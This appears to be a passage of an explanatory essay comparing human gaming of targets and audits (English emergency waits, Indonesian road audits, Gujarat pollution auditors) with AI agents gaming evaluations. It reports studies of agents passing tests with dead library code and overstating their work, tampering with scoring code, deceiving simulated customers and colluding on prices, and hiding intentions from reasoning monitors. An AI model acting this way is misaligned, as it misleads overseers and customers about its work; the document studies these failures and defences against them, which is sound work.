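Both remedies depend on the monitor running. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined whether local governments, which operate many of the monitors, switched them off when they expected bad air. The study tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

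### A gamed target that saved lives

Targets and inspections may achieve something even when institutions game them, as happened when English emergency departments cancelled operations for a check week in 2003 and when patients were left waiting in ambulances. Bevan and Hood point out that a government can't tell from a good score which of four things has happened. The service may really have improved, or it may have improved only where someone was measuring, at the expense of everything else. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or they may have altered the figures.

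One way to find out is to look at something the target didn't reward, as researchers did with second exams in schools. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) looked at whether patients died. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, a share the government later reduced to 95 per cent. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target for a week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from treating an average one. Managers could also lose their jobs.

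Hospitals responded to the four-hour target much as companies did to the zero-profit line, and a huge number of patients left the emergency department just before the limit. To estimate waiting times without the target, Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the waits well away from four hours and compared it with the real figures. The target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from over four hours to under.

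Some of this was gaming. To stop the clock, doctors admitted more patients to wards, where the extra patients received very little treatment. These admissions were apparently placeholders, but they raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. The reduction shrank to 3 per cent after a year, partly because more patients had died of other causes by then and partly because some of the early benefit had faded.

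Either faster care or the extra admissions could have saved these patients. Gruber and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing groups. The target shortened waits by different amounts depending on how severe the case was, but its effect on the chance of admission was similar. Its effect on admissions did vary with how crowded the wards were, while its effect on waits was similar. The reduction in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that faster care saved the patients. The economists acknowledge on VoxEU that these comparisons don't prove cause.

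The estimate of 14 per cent also assumes that doctors didn't choose whom to hurry according to who was likely to survive. The economists tested this with characteristics that treatment can't change, such as age, and found little difference between the patients whom doctors hurried and those who still waited over four hours. Doctors could still have noticed signs of illness that the records omit. Another assumption is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. Moving that cut-off between 160 and 200 minutes made little difference to the results.

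There were no consistent national records of waiting times before 2004, so nobody can simply compare deaths before and after the English target. That comparison is possible in Australia, where Western Australia introduced a similar four-hour rule in 2009 and a national four-hour target covered other parts of the country. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 Australian hospitals found less overcrowding but no clear effect on deaths within 30 days. The English result is good evidence that a gamed target can save lives, but not that four-hour targets always do.

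The English target probably worked because a short wait is valuable in itself. Black (2022) argues in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that waits well beyond four hours increase deaths among patients who need a bed. A hospital trying only to improve its figures would still have to get many patients seen sooner, and those patients would benefit. A Soviet approval stamp had no value in itself, so a factory that got one by tricking the inspector had still produced a bad moped.

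A target can therefore do more good than harm despite a good deal of gaming, if enough of the improvement is real. Suppose it brings 100 more patients under four hours. Sixty get faster care, a benefit of 5 points each, and the other 40 only move to a ward, a harm of 2 points each. The total benefit is 300 points and the total harm is 80. The benefit would still be larger if only 29 of the 100 patients got faster care.

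That calculation leaves out anyone the target doesn't cover. The eye hospital that delayed follow-up appointments also had a worthwhile target, since new patients benefit from prompt treatment. But the easiest way to meet it was to take appointments from people who were already losing their sight. Emergency departments could make a similar trade by neglecting a patient who has already waited five hours and can no longer count as a success. Such a target does good when it measures something that matters directly to people, when real improvement is at least as easy as faking it, and when the work it displaces matters less.

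## Whether AI agents do the same

The case for expecting deadline gaming from AI agents rests on precedent. Factories, companies, schools and hospitals have little in common, yet people in all of them raised a score at the expense of what came later. The argument is that four circumstances led them to do it, and that AI agents work under the same four:

1. Someone judges the work at a fixed moment.
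2. Raising the score is cheaper than raising the work's lasting value.
3. The score shapes behaviour.
4. Nobody returns later to check the work and act on the result.

If any of these circumstances doesn't hold for AI agents, the human precedent is much weaker. A circumstance can also hold during training but not when the agent is in use.

### A fixed moment and a cheap score

Most agents are judged at a fixed point, the end of a training episode or test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, so unsold stock and loyal customers don't count.

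An agent often decides when it has finished, whereas a Soviet factory director could not change the deadline. An agent without a time limit has no reason to rush, so storming (hurrying to meet a quota just before the deadline) is a poor guide to what it will do. Cosmetic work is a better guide because it can happen whenever a check has gaps, even without a deadline.

How much effort a good score takes depends on the task. Rogero (2026) reviews the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of dangers from advanced AI. In one of Rogero's examples, the coding software company Cursor had an AI model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up an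 answer takes little effort and earns full marks. But a copied repair still repairs the program, so the main loss is that the score no longer measures what the agent can do on a new problem.

### A near-perfect score without a library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, tested more directly whether a visible score changes what agents deliver. Two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework and deliver it as a library, a set of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own applications. The agents had the original table as their specification, so there was little room for misunderstanding.

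The score was the number of hidden tests passed, out of 222. These tests sorted columns, selected rows and so on, as a user would. A test can't click on a library, so the tests ran on a demo, a small application that was supposed to use the library. An agent could therefore write the sorting code directly into the demo and pass every sorting test, even if the library couldn't sort.

Each agent attempted the task nine times. In three attempts, it had no access to the tests. In three others, it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, it had the same access but looser instructions without that warning.

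| | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with part of the library dead or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Access, with the warning | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Access, looser instructions | 6 | 221 to 222 | 5 |

Agents without access to the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries, which failed 52 tests on average. With access, 7 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222 even though part of the library was dead or missing. One agent that had access but never ran the tests scored 161. In another run, the agent put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library, but its closing message still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had built.

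Ma and colleagues confirmed which parts of the library were dead by replacing their functions with ones that did nothing and running the tests again. For example, a Claude run and a GPT run both passed all 29 tests of column resizing. With the library's resizing code disabled, the Claude run passed only 17, while the GPT run still passed 29 because its demo had its own copy of the code. The researchers repeated this for all 12 parts they had classed as dead, and the score never changed. It fell each time they disabled one of three parts that the demo did use.

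A dead part might work perfectly for a programmer who used it, but the tests provide no evidence either way. Parts were missing in three of the seven runs, but one library from the runs without tests also had no component for arrow-key navigation, so it is unclear whether access to the tests made agents leave more out. Access more clearly affected what a customer could learn from the score. The library without arrow-key navigation scored 177, a warning that something was wrong, while the run with no library scored 221.

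The zero in the table's first row is also partly due to the study's design. Agents that didn't have the tests delivered no demo that the tests could run on, so the researchers wrote demos and connected them to the agents' libraries. Those demos were very unlikely to bypass the libraries. A fairer comparison would have asked every agent for both a library and a demo.

Other evidence from the same runs does suggest that access to the tests changed how the agents worked. One GPT agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the testing software), and then delivered no library code for selection, sorting or resizing. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access and none in the six runs with it.

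Saving effort can explain why an agent leaves out part of a library, but not why it builds the part and then does extra work by writing the same behaviour again in the demo. Claude also got full marks (222) with a fully working library in four of its six runs with access, so it didn't need a shortcut. Perhaps an agent that fixes failing tests one at a time tends to make each repair in the demo, where the failure appears.

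The experiment covers one task and two agents, and both developers have released newer models since. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Evidence from ordinary use is more limited, but Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a severe case.

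### The next task

Deadline gaming should make code harder to work with for whoever changes it next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 software projects. They ran each agent twice on the second and third tasks, once on code that human developers had left and once on code containing the agent's own earlier changes. The task, the agent and the hidden tests were the same in both runs, so a consistent difference had to come from the starting code.

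Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. This is unlikely to be chance, because on the first task, where both runs started with identical code, the runs that would later build on their own work did 1.8 points better.

Pan and colleagues then separated out the cases in which the agent's earlier code already failed an earlier task's test. The last column of the table uses a stricter standard, which requires the agent to solve the new task and pass all earlier tests.

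| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | Change under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |

Weighted by size, the first group accounts for about 92 per cent of the new tasks lost. The second group showed no measurable handicap. Without the tasks that the agent's earlier work had already finished and a few that hit technical errors, the difference is +2.7 points under the stricter standard, with a likely range of −0.5 to +6.1. For solving the new task alone, the range is −3.8 to +1.6, so a small handicap is still possible.

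This result is evidence against hidden decay being the main problem with agents' work. A cosmetic repair passes its check and fails later, but most of the trouble here came from work that failed its tests at the time, and a customer who ran the same tests on delivery would have rejected it immediately. Agents solved the first task in about 43 per cent of attempts, and the experiment carried their code into the next task whether or not it had solved the first. In 28 per cent of the cases with an earlier failure, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task.

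Hidden decay did occur in individual cases. One agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The human developer had fixed the problem once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then the project gained new code that relied on the developer's broader fix, and on the third task the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

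Such cases might be more common when agents are under pressure to pass a test they can see. The agents in this experiment never saw the tests, so they couldn't tailor their work to them. The changes were also small, typically 17 lines in the developers' versions, and slow damage has little time to build up over a sequence of three tasks.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, followed agents that wrote a whole program from nothing and then extended it through three to eight stages. Their benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and they ran it on 15 models. One of their measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions. They weight each function by

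C × √L,

where C is the number of independent routes through the function and L is its length in lines. A function counts as very complicated if C is above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function with 16 routes and 100 lines, which weighs 160, and ten small functions with 4 routes and 25 lines each, which weigh 20 apiece. Erosion is 160 out of 360, or 44 per cent. If an agent adds a new feature to the large function, taking it to 25 routes and 144 lines, erosion rises to 60 per cent. If it put the feature into seven more small functions instead, erosion would fall to 32 per cent.

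Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the agents' attempts. Their code was about twice as eroded as that in 473 open-source projects, which deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Telling agents to write good code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline.

The effects of erosion are less clear. Agents passed all the tests of core functions at 64.6 per cent of stages at the start and 35.5 per cent at the end, but the later stages may have been harder. Pan and colleagues avoided that problem by running the same task from two starting points, and none of the code properties they measured predicted when an agent's earlier work would make the next task fail. The two findings are compatible if messy code takes longer than three small tasks to do harm. In any case, Orlanski and colleagues hid both the tests and the quality measures from the agents, so the agents can't have been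 sacrificing quality to raise a score they could see.

In ordinary use, somebody usually returns to the work, because the next task starts from the same code. But in these experiments, returning achieved little by itself. When agents built on their own code that already failed an earlier test, only 1.9 per cent of the tasks ended with every test passing. Each task began in a fresh session, so the agent had no memory of writing the fault, and nobody had asked it to look for one.

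### A year of selling snacks

The simulated vending business is a longer job with an obvious deadline. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a 2026 working paper in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 AI models each run such a business for a simulated year. The models started with $500 and a little stock. They were told to maximise profit, with no instruction to behave badly and no rule against it.

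Many agents behaved badly. They refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid taking returns, and agreed on prices with competitors. Agents paid a fee for the text they generated, including their reasoning, so thinking about a complaint cost them money. Over time, some stopped weighing refund requests and dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly.

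This is an example of narrowing the work to what the judge measures. Refusing a refund leaves the bank balance higher, and the customer's anger isn't counted in the score. But it's unclear whether the agents were responding to the deadline. The Harvard Gazette account mentions no change in conduct as the year ended, and the fee for thinking could explain the growing neglect of refunds just as well. Agents responding to the deadline would presumably have treated customers worse in December than in June, when an angry customer could still take business elsewhere. Running the same business with an unannounced end date would help separate the two explanations.

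Newer models have continued to behave badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids. But agents may treat simulated customers worse than real ones. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post about a later run, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

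### Lack of skill or lack of motive

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that bonuses and penalties are designed for people who could do better but would rather not, such as a chief executive who puts personal gain ahead of the shareholders. He writes that AI agents such as a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation "lack competence, not motivation." This objection would undermine the whole comparison with people.

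Fines, prison and disgrace also have no obvious deterrent effect on AI agents, which by default don't value money, freedom or reputation. Developers could try to make agents care about money, but an agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest with its customers.

The maintenance experiment supports Kolt, since most of the loss came from agents that tried a task and failed. The missing library is harder to explain as a lack of skill, because the same two agents built libraries with working sorting and selection when they had no tests to run. Their closing messages are ambiguous, since an agent that reports a library it hasn't delivered may be misrepresenting its work or may have failed to notice the gap, which would be a kind of incompetence. Ma and colleagues see evidence for both.

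Another, more general reply to Kolt is that training can favour high-scoring behaviour even if the agent wants nothing. Rogero gives an example from OpenAI, which used an automatic grader to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The grader happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models started bringing up goblins. In another case, a model trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

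A simplified calculation shows how quickly training can make a shortcut common. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task. The shortcut passes the tests 90 per cent of the time, and honest work passes 40 per cent of the time. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the shortcut's share rises from 10 per cent to 20, 36, 56, 74 and then 87 per cent over five rounds. Real training methods use different formulas, but they also favour behaviour that passes more often.

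An agent that struggles with a task is more likely to learn a shortcut. If honest work also passed 90 per cent of the time, the shortcut would have no advantage and its share would stay at 10 per cent. Similarly, the Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets seem to have been hiding poor results.

### Deterrence and selection

A penalty can change behaviour through deterrence or selection. It deters a worker who foresees it and acts to avoid it. Training an AI agent is a form of selection, because it strengthens behaviour that scored well and weakens behaviour that scored badly, whether or not the agent foresaw the penalty. Organisations also select among people, though more slowly, by promoting managers who meet their targets and dismissing those who don't.

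Managers and AI agents in training respond differently to rare penalties. A manager who hears that one director in a thousand goes to prison may behave better without ever meeting that director. If a developer catches one use of a shortcut in a thousand and gives it a reward of zero, the shortcut's average reward falls by only a thousandth, and the agent's use of it keeps growing almost as fast as before. A much larger penalty could make up for the rarity on average, but the agent would learn nothing from it until the developer caught a case during training.

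Selection operates only while the developer is training the model. All the experiments described above used finished models, so nothing the agents did during the experiments earned a reward or changed the models. The agents' habits could have come from earlier training on test scores, from the text the models learned from, or from the instructions they received.

A model can still respond to an expected penalty after its training has ended. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules", and suggests that it refused more from fear of consequences than from ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons. An agent's written reasoning may not show why it made a choice, but if it does, Kolt's claim that penalties have little effect on agents is too strong for some current models.

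This kind of deterrence could lead an agent to behave well where it expects a check and badly elsewhere, like the counties with cleaner air on monitored days. Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded in the same simulation but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the people running the test tried to get it to. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* offers the speculative explanation that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do.

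Selection may itself produce agents that consider what the judge wants. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems. The researchers gave the model o3 different beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader wanted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favored what it believed the grader wanted. If selection does have this effect, an agent could start training on a score with no motive and end up acting much as if it had one.

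Asking for honest work is a weak substitute for either mechanism. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent both with the original instructions and with a request not to cheat. It rose to 95 per cent when the instructions asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

### Human causes that agents lack

Several causes of deadline gaming in people have no direct counterpart in AI agents. An agent doesn't get tired, so a hard final week doesn't leave it exhausted the week after. The closest equivalent to fatigue is a limit or a charge on how much text the agent can generate, and the vending agents cut corners when thinking cost them money. In the library experiment, no run hit a time or length limit, so neither limit explains the missing code.

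Late supplies matter less too. A coding agent normally has the files it needs from the start, whereas a Soviet factory could wait two weeks for parts. That makes bad agent work easier to interpret, because one common innocent explanation is gone. (It could come back for an agent that depends on other agents to deliver their share first.)

An agent graded on a single episode can't pull work forward from a later one. It also has no reason to hold back, as Soviet managers did to keep their next quota low. Developers may well give a better model harder tasks, but a reward that depends only on the current episode doesn't favour holding back to get easier tasks later.

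Agents presumably don't fear losing their jobs as executives do, but an agent whose session ends when it delivers its work has in effect left before any damage appears. Any later consequence has to fall on something that still exists, such as the model's next round of training or the company that supplied the model.

### Four conditions for a remedy

A remedy that works on people should carry over to an AI agent only if it meets four conditions.

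A defect can lead to a penalty only if someone finds it while they can still act on it. A failed test reveals the defect immediately. The dead library code became visible only because the researchers deliberately disabled it, and the narrow fix to the scheduling program came to light two tasks later.

Someone must also be able to trace the defect to the work that caused it. To make this possible, Pan and colleagues first applied the human developers' changes in order and confirmed that all the earlier tests kept passing, except a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. When a test failed after an agent's changes, they could then rule out a conflict that was already in the project. Tracing is much harder in a company where several agents and people edit the same files every day.

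The consequence then has to change whatever produces the behaviour, which for an AI agent is the model. During training, a consequence does this by changing the reward. Once the model is in use, a customer's complaint changes it only if the complaint affects later training or costs the developer enough money that the developer decides to change the model. Telling an agent about a penalty may influence how it acts in that session, but doesn't change the model.

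Finally, the remedy must not lead to a worse form of gaming, as closer scrutiny of company accounts may have done by pushing executives towards cutting research. AI developers have met a similar problem when reading models' written reasoning to catch reward hacking. This helps, but Rogero reports that when developers also based part of the training reward on what they found in the reasoning, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

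## Audits and unannounced checks

An audit is a closer look at a sample of work by someone who didn't do it. A deadline check usually has to cover every job, so it tends to be shallow. An inspector with 33 hours and 1,000 jobs can spend two minutes on each, or 40 minutes on each of 50. Forty minutes is long enough to examine the work in detail, as the researchers did with the dead code in the library experiment.

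An audit can also be unpredictable and independent. A worker who doesn't know which jobs an auditor will open can't save careful work for those jobs. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test because the test always took the same form. An independent auditor gains nothing from a favourable result, unlike the quality staff in Soviet factories, who depended on the director.

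### When to keep a check secret

Announcing checks in advance sometimes deters more violations than keeping them secret. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with police patrols. Suppose a road has 100 stretches, the police can watch 10 of them, and speeding along one stretch is worth $5 to a driver. If the patrols hide, speeding on any stretch carries a 10 per cent chance of a fine. With a $100 fine, speeding costs an average of $10 a stretch, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. With a $30 fine, it costs only $3, so they speed on all 100 stretches. In that case the police should announce where they are, because drivers will at least slow down on those 10 stretches.

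The same reasoning applies to exams. If the questions are secret, pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject, but pupils who find learning hard may decide that any one topic is too unlikely to come up to be worth studying. Lazear concludes that teachers should tell these pupils exactly what the test requires.

The same arithmetic applies to training an AI agent, because training reinforces the behaviour with the higher average reward. A weak agent facing secret tests on a hard task may score zero whatever it does, so a developer might do better to show it the most important requirements. Secret tests suit an agent that can already do the whole job, as the agents in the library experiment could. Those that were able to run the tests often neglected the library.

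An auditor with too few staff to deter everyone all the time can concentrate its checks in short crackdowns. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. Suppose people behave well only if they expect 20 per cent of their work to be checked, but the auditor has enough staff to check only 5 per cent. Spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. Checking 20 per cent in one week out of four, and announcing each crackdown as it starts, produces good behaviour for a quarter of the time.

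A crackdown works only on someone who knows it is under way. A model in training that couldn't tell crackdown weeks from ordinary ones would respond to the average rate of 5 per cent. If it could tell them apart, the result would hardly be better, because it would learn to behave well only during crackdowns.

### Road-building in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits that were announced in advance. In 2003, 608 villages on Java were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. Auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 villages, chosen by lottery, officials learned before building began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

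To measure theft, engineers dug ten small pits in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They used local surveys to price the materials and labour. They also built four short roads of their own to find out how much material disappears without any theft. Missing spending was the difference between what the village claimed to have spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

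In the villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in the villages with one. Olken's estimates of the reduction range from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the method and the costs included, and the smallest is not statistically significant. The audits helped even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, a perception noted in *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

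The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to produce the improvement, without auditors arriving and correcting problems. The engineers measured every road before the final audits took place, and villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their audit.

An audit did not guarantee a penalty, which helps explain why nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger. These were suspicious but proved nothing, and village officials rarely faced prosecution. Where the village head had an election coming up within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent.

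Audits also changed who got the work. About 30 per cent of surveyed households had someone in a paid job on the road. A guaranteed audit raised the chance of such a job by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 for relatives of the project's head. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had built it. Olken suggests that officials who could no longer steal as much money gave their families jobs instead.

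Alternatively, officials worried about an audit may have hired people they trusted. If so, they should also have hired more people with many social connections, but Olken found no clear sign of that. Relatives were also more likely than others to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. The evidence is only suggestive, as Olken acknowledges.

The trial also included attempts to get ordinary villagers to keep watch, by inviting them to meetings and collecting anonymous comments, but these had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the villagers' involvement reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. People may stop checking when they think an official is doing it for them. Similarly, a customer who hears that a supplier audits its AI agents might read the agents' work less carefully.

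### Paying the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

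For two years, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

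Toward the end, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) at those plants as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. A reading slightly under the limit passes without looking too good to be true, much like a Soviet factory's report of 100.9 per cent of plan.

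The new rules reduced false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the repeat visits found 14 per cent there.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants under the new rules was also 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. An improvement still present six months after the audit is a better sign of lasting value than a good reading on the day, particularly since auditors arranged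 their visits in advance and plants could prepare for them.

Because all the changes came together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat visits, auditors could take the higher pay and go on inventing readings. Repeat visits without the lottery would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency, since lenient auditors get hired again. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped separately, but the evidence for that doesn't come from the trial's random assignment.

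### How much work to audit

The number of audits needed to make honest work score higher than cosmetic work on average depends on the penalty. Suppose a pass earns 100 points, and honest work passes 60 per cent of the time while cosmetic work passes 95 per cent of the time. Without audits, honest work earns an average of 60 points and cosmetic work 95. Suppose also that an audit exposes 80 per cent of the cosmetic passes it examines.

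If an auditor examines a share p of all passes, and exposure costs L points in total, cosmetic work earns

95 − 0.95 × 0.80 × p × L = 95 − 0.76pL.

Honest work is the better choice once this falls below 60, which happens when p exceeds 35 / (0.76L). If an exposed worker loses only the 100 points, L is 100 and the auditor has to examine more than 46 per cent of passes. If there is also a fine of 200, L is 300 and slightly over 15 per cent is enough.

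The worker's skill matters as much as the fine. With no fine, an audit rate of 7 per cent is enough to keep a worker honest if their honest attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, but the rate must be almost 99 per cent if they pass only 20 per cent of the time. Helping workers do the job properly can therefore replace a lot of auditing, and setting tasks that are far too hard makes auditing almost useless.

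Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 10 per cent of the honest passes they examine, the expected reward for honest work falls and the required audit rate rises.

| Total loss when condemned | Audit rate needed, no false alarms | Audit rate needed, 10% false alarms | Honest attempts condemned at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 50% | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 15% | 17% | 1 in 100 |
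| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3 in 10,000 |

In every row with false alarms, honest workers lose an average of 3 points per attempt. A larger penalty concentrates that loss on fewer workers. Three in a hundred losing 100 points each may be tolerable, but few people would accept a job in which an auditor's honest mistake could lose them 10,000 points.

False alarms also become a bigger share of all accusations as audits deter more cosmetic passes. Suppose deterrence has cut cosmetic passes to 5 per cent of the total. In 1,000 audits, the auditor exposes 40 of the 50 cosmetic passes and wrongly accuses 95 of the 950 honest ones, so 70 per cent of the accusations are false. A second opinion before any penalty is therefore most useful when cosmetic passes are rare.

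### Penalties with no bankruptcy limit

Fines have a practical ceiling because a person or company can run out of money. A penalty in AI training is only a number, so a developer could set it at minus 9,900 and audit one pass in 200, as in the bottom row of the table, but there are several reasons not to.

One problem is that the model may seldom receive the penalty. With an audit rate of 0.5 per cent, there is a two-in-three chance that a batch of 100 cosmetic passes will contain no exposed case, and training on such a batch reinforces cosmetic work.

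Large penalties also make the auditor's errors more harmful. If the developer keeps auditing half of all passes and raises the fine above 1,900 points, false alarms alone push the average reward for honest work below zero. An agent would then do better by failing on purpose. A smaller fine can also do harm if the errors follow a pattern. For example, an auditor that mistakes unusual solutions for tricks would teach the agent to avoid unusual solutions, including good ones.

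Training methods that divide rewards by their standard deviation also cancel most of the extra penalty. Suppose that of 16 attempts at a task, nine pass and earn 100, six fail and earn 0, and an audit exposes the remaining one.

| Adjusted reward | Fine of 200 | Fine of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing attempts | +0.71 | +0.27 |
| Failing attempts | −0.56 | +0.25 |
| Exposed attempt | −3.1 | −3.9 |

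Raising the fine a hundredfold barely changes the penalty the model receives, but it makes failing look almost as good as passing, so the model learns very little about how to do the task. A moderate fine with more audits is safer than a huge fine with hardly any.

### Checking an agent's work

Independent grading of an AI agent starts with scoring its work where the agent can't alter the score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked two small open models to improve other machine-learning models in a workspace that included the scoring code. The agents changed that code in about half of their attempts. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the workspace, these changes had no effect. With this safeguard, the typical run took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

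The figure of one half may be weak evidence about agents in general. The experiment used two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design could have accounted for nearly all of the tampering, and both models are far weaker than current ones. The result for the protection is more informative because it doesn't depend on how often agents try to tamper. But the protection was incomplete on its own. In scripted attacks, a program could still cheat by reading the test answers during training until the researchers blocked that too.

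Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models security tasks and banned certain shortcuts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterward, they said this was wrong less than half the time.

Hidden tests are harder to anticipate if they change between episodes. If a developer uses the same ones every time, the agent can learn from its rewards what they cover, even without reading them. A developer with 1,000 possible tests could instead draw 50 at random for each episode. A shortcut that breaks 10 per cent of the program's behaviour would then have about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 50. But a shortcut that breaks only 1 per cent would pass about 60 per cent of the time, so rare faults need a different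 kind of check.

Inspecting a random sample provides that depth. An inspector could try to use the library in a new application and would immediately find it missing. Inspecting every training episode this way would be too slow, but a developer could inspect some of them and reduce the reward for those that fail. A customer could likewise inspect a few deliveries from each batch and send the whole batch back if too many fail.

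Unannounced checkpoints show how an agent reached its result. Xuan and colleagues argue that tests of agents should measure things the final result can't show, such as whether an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. Unannounced checks are easier in software than they were in factories, because a developer can copy the agent's files in the middle of a task and test the copy without the agent noticing. But honest work is often broken halfway through. A program may not run for an hour while a programmer replaces an old component, and an agent penalised for this would learn to avoid large repairs. Checkpoints are therefore better for spotting suspicious steps, such as an edit to the tests, than for scoring unfinished work.

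### Who checks the AI grader

People can't inspect millions of training episodes, so developers often use an AI grader, a model that scores another model's work. Its error rate is hard to determine. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same AI monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of harmful actions, depending on how researchers had produced the examples. That monitor was looking for dangerous behaviour rather than poor work, but a grader's miss rate could depend on the examples in the same way.

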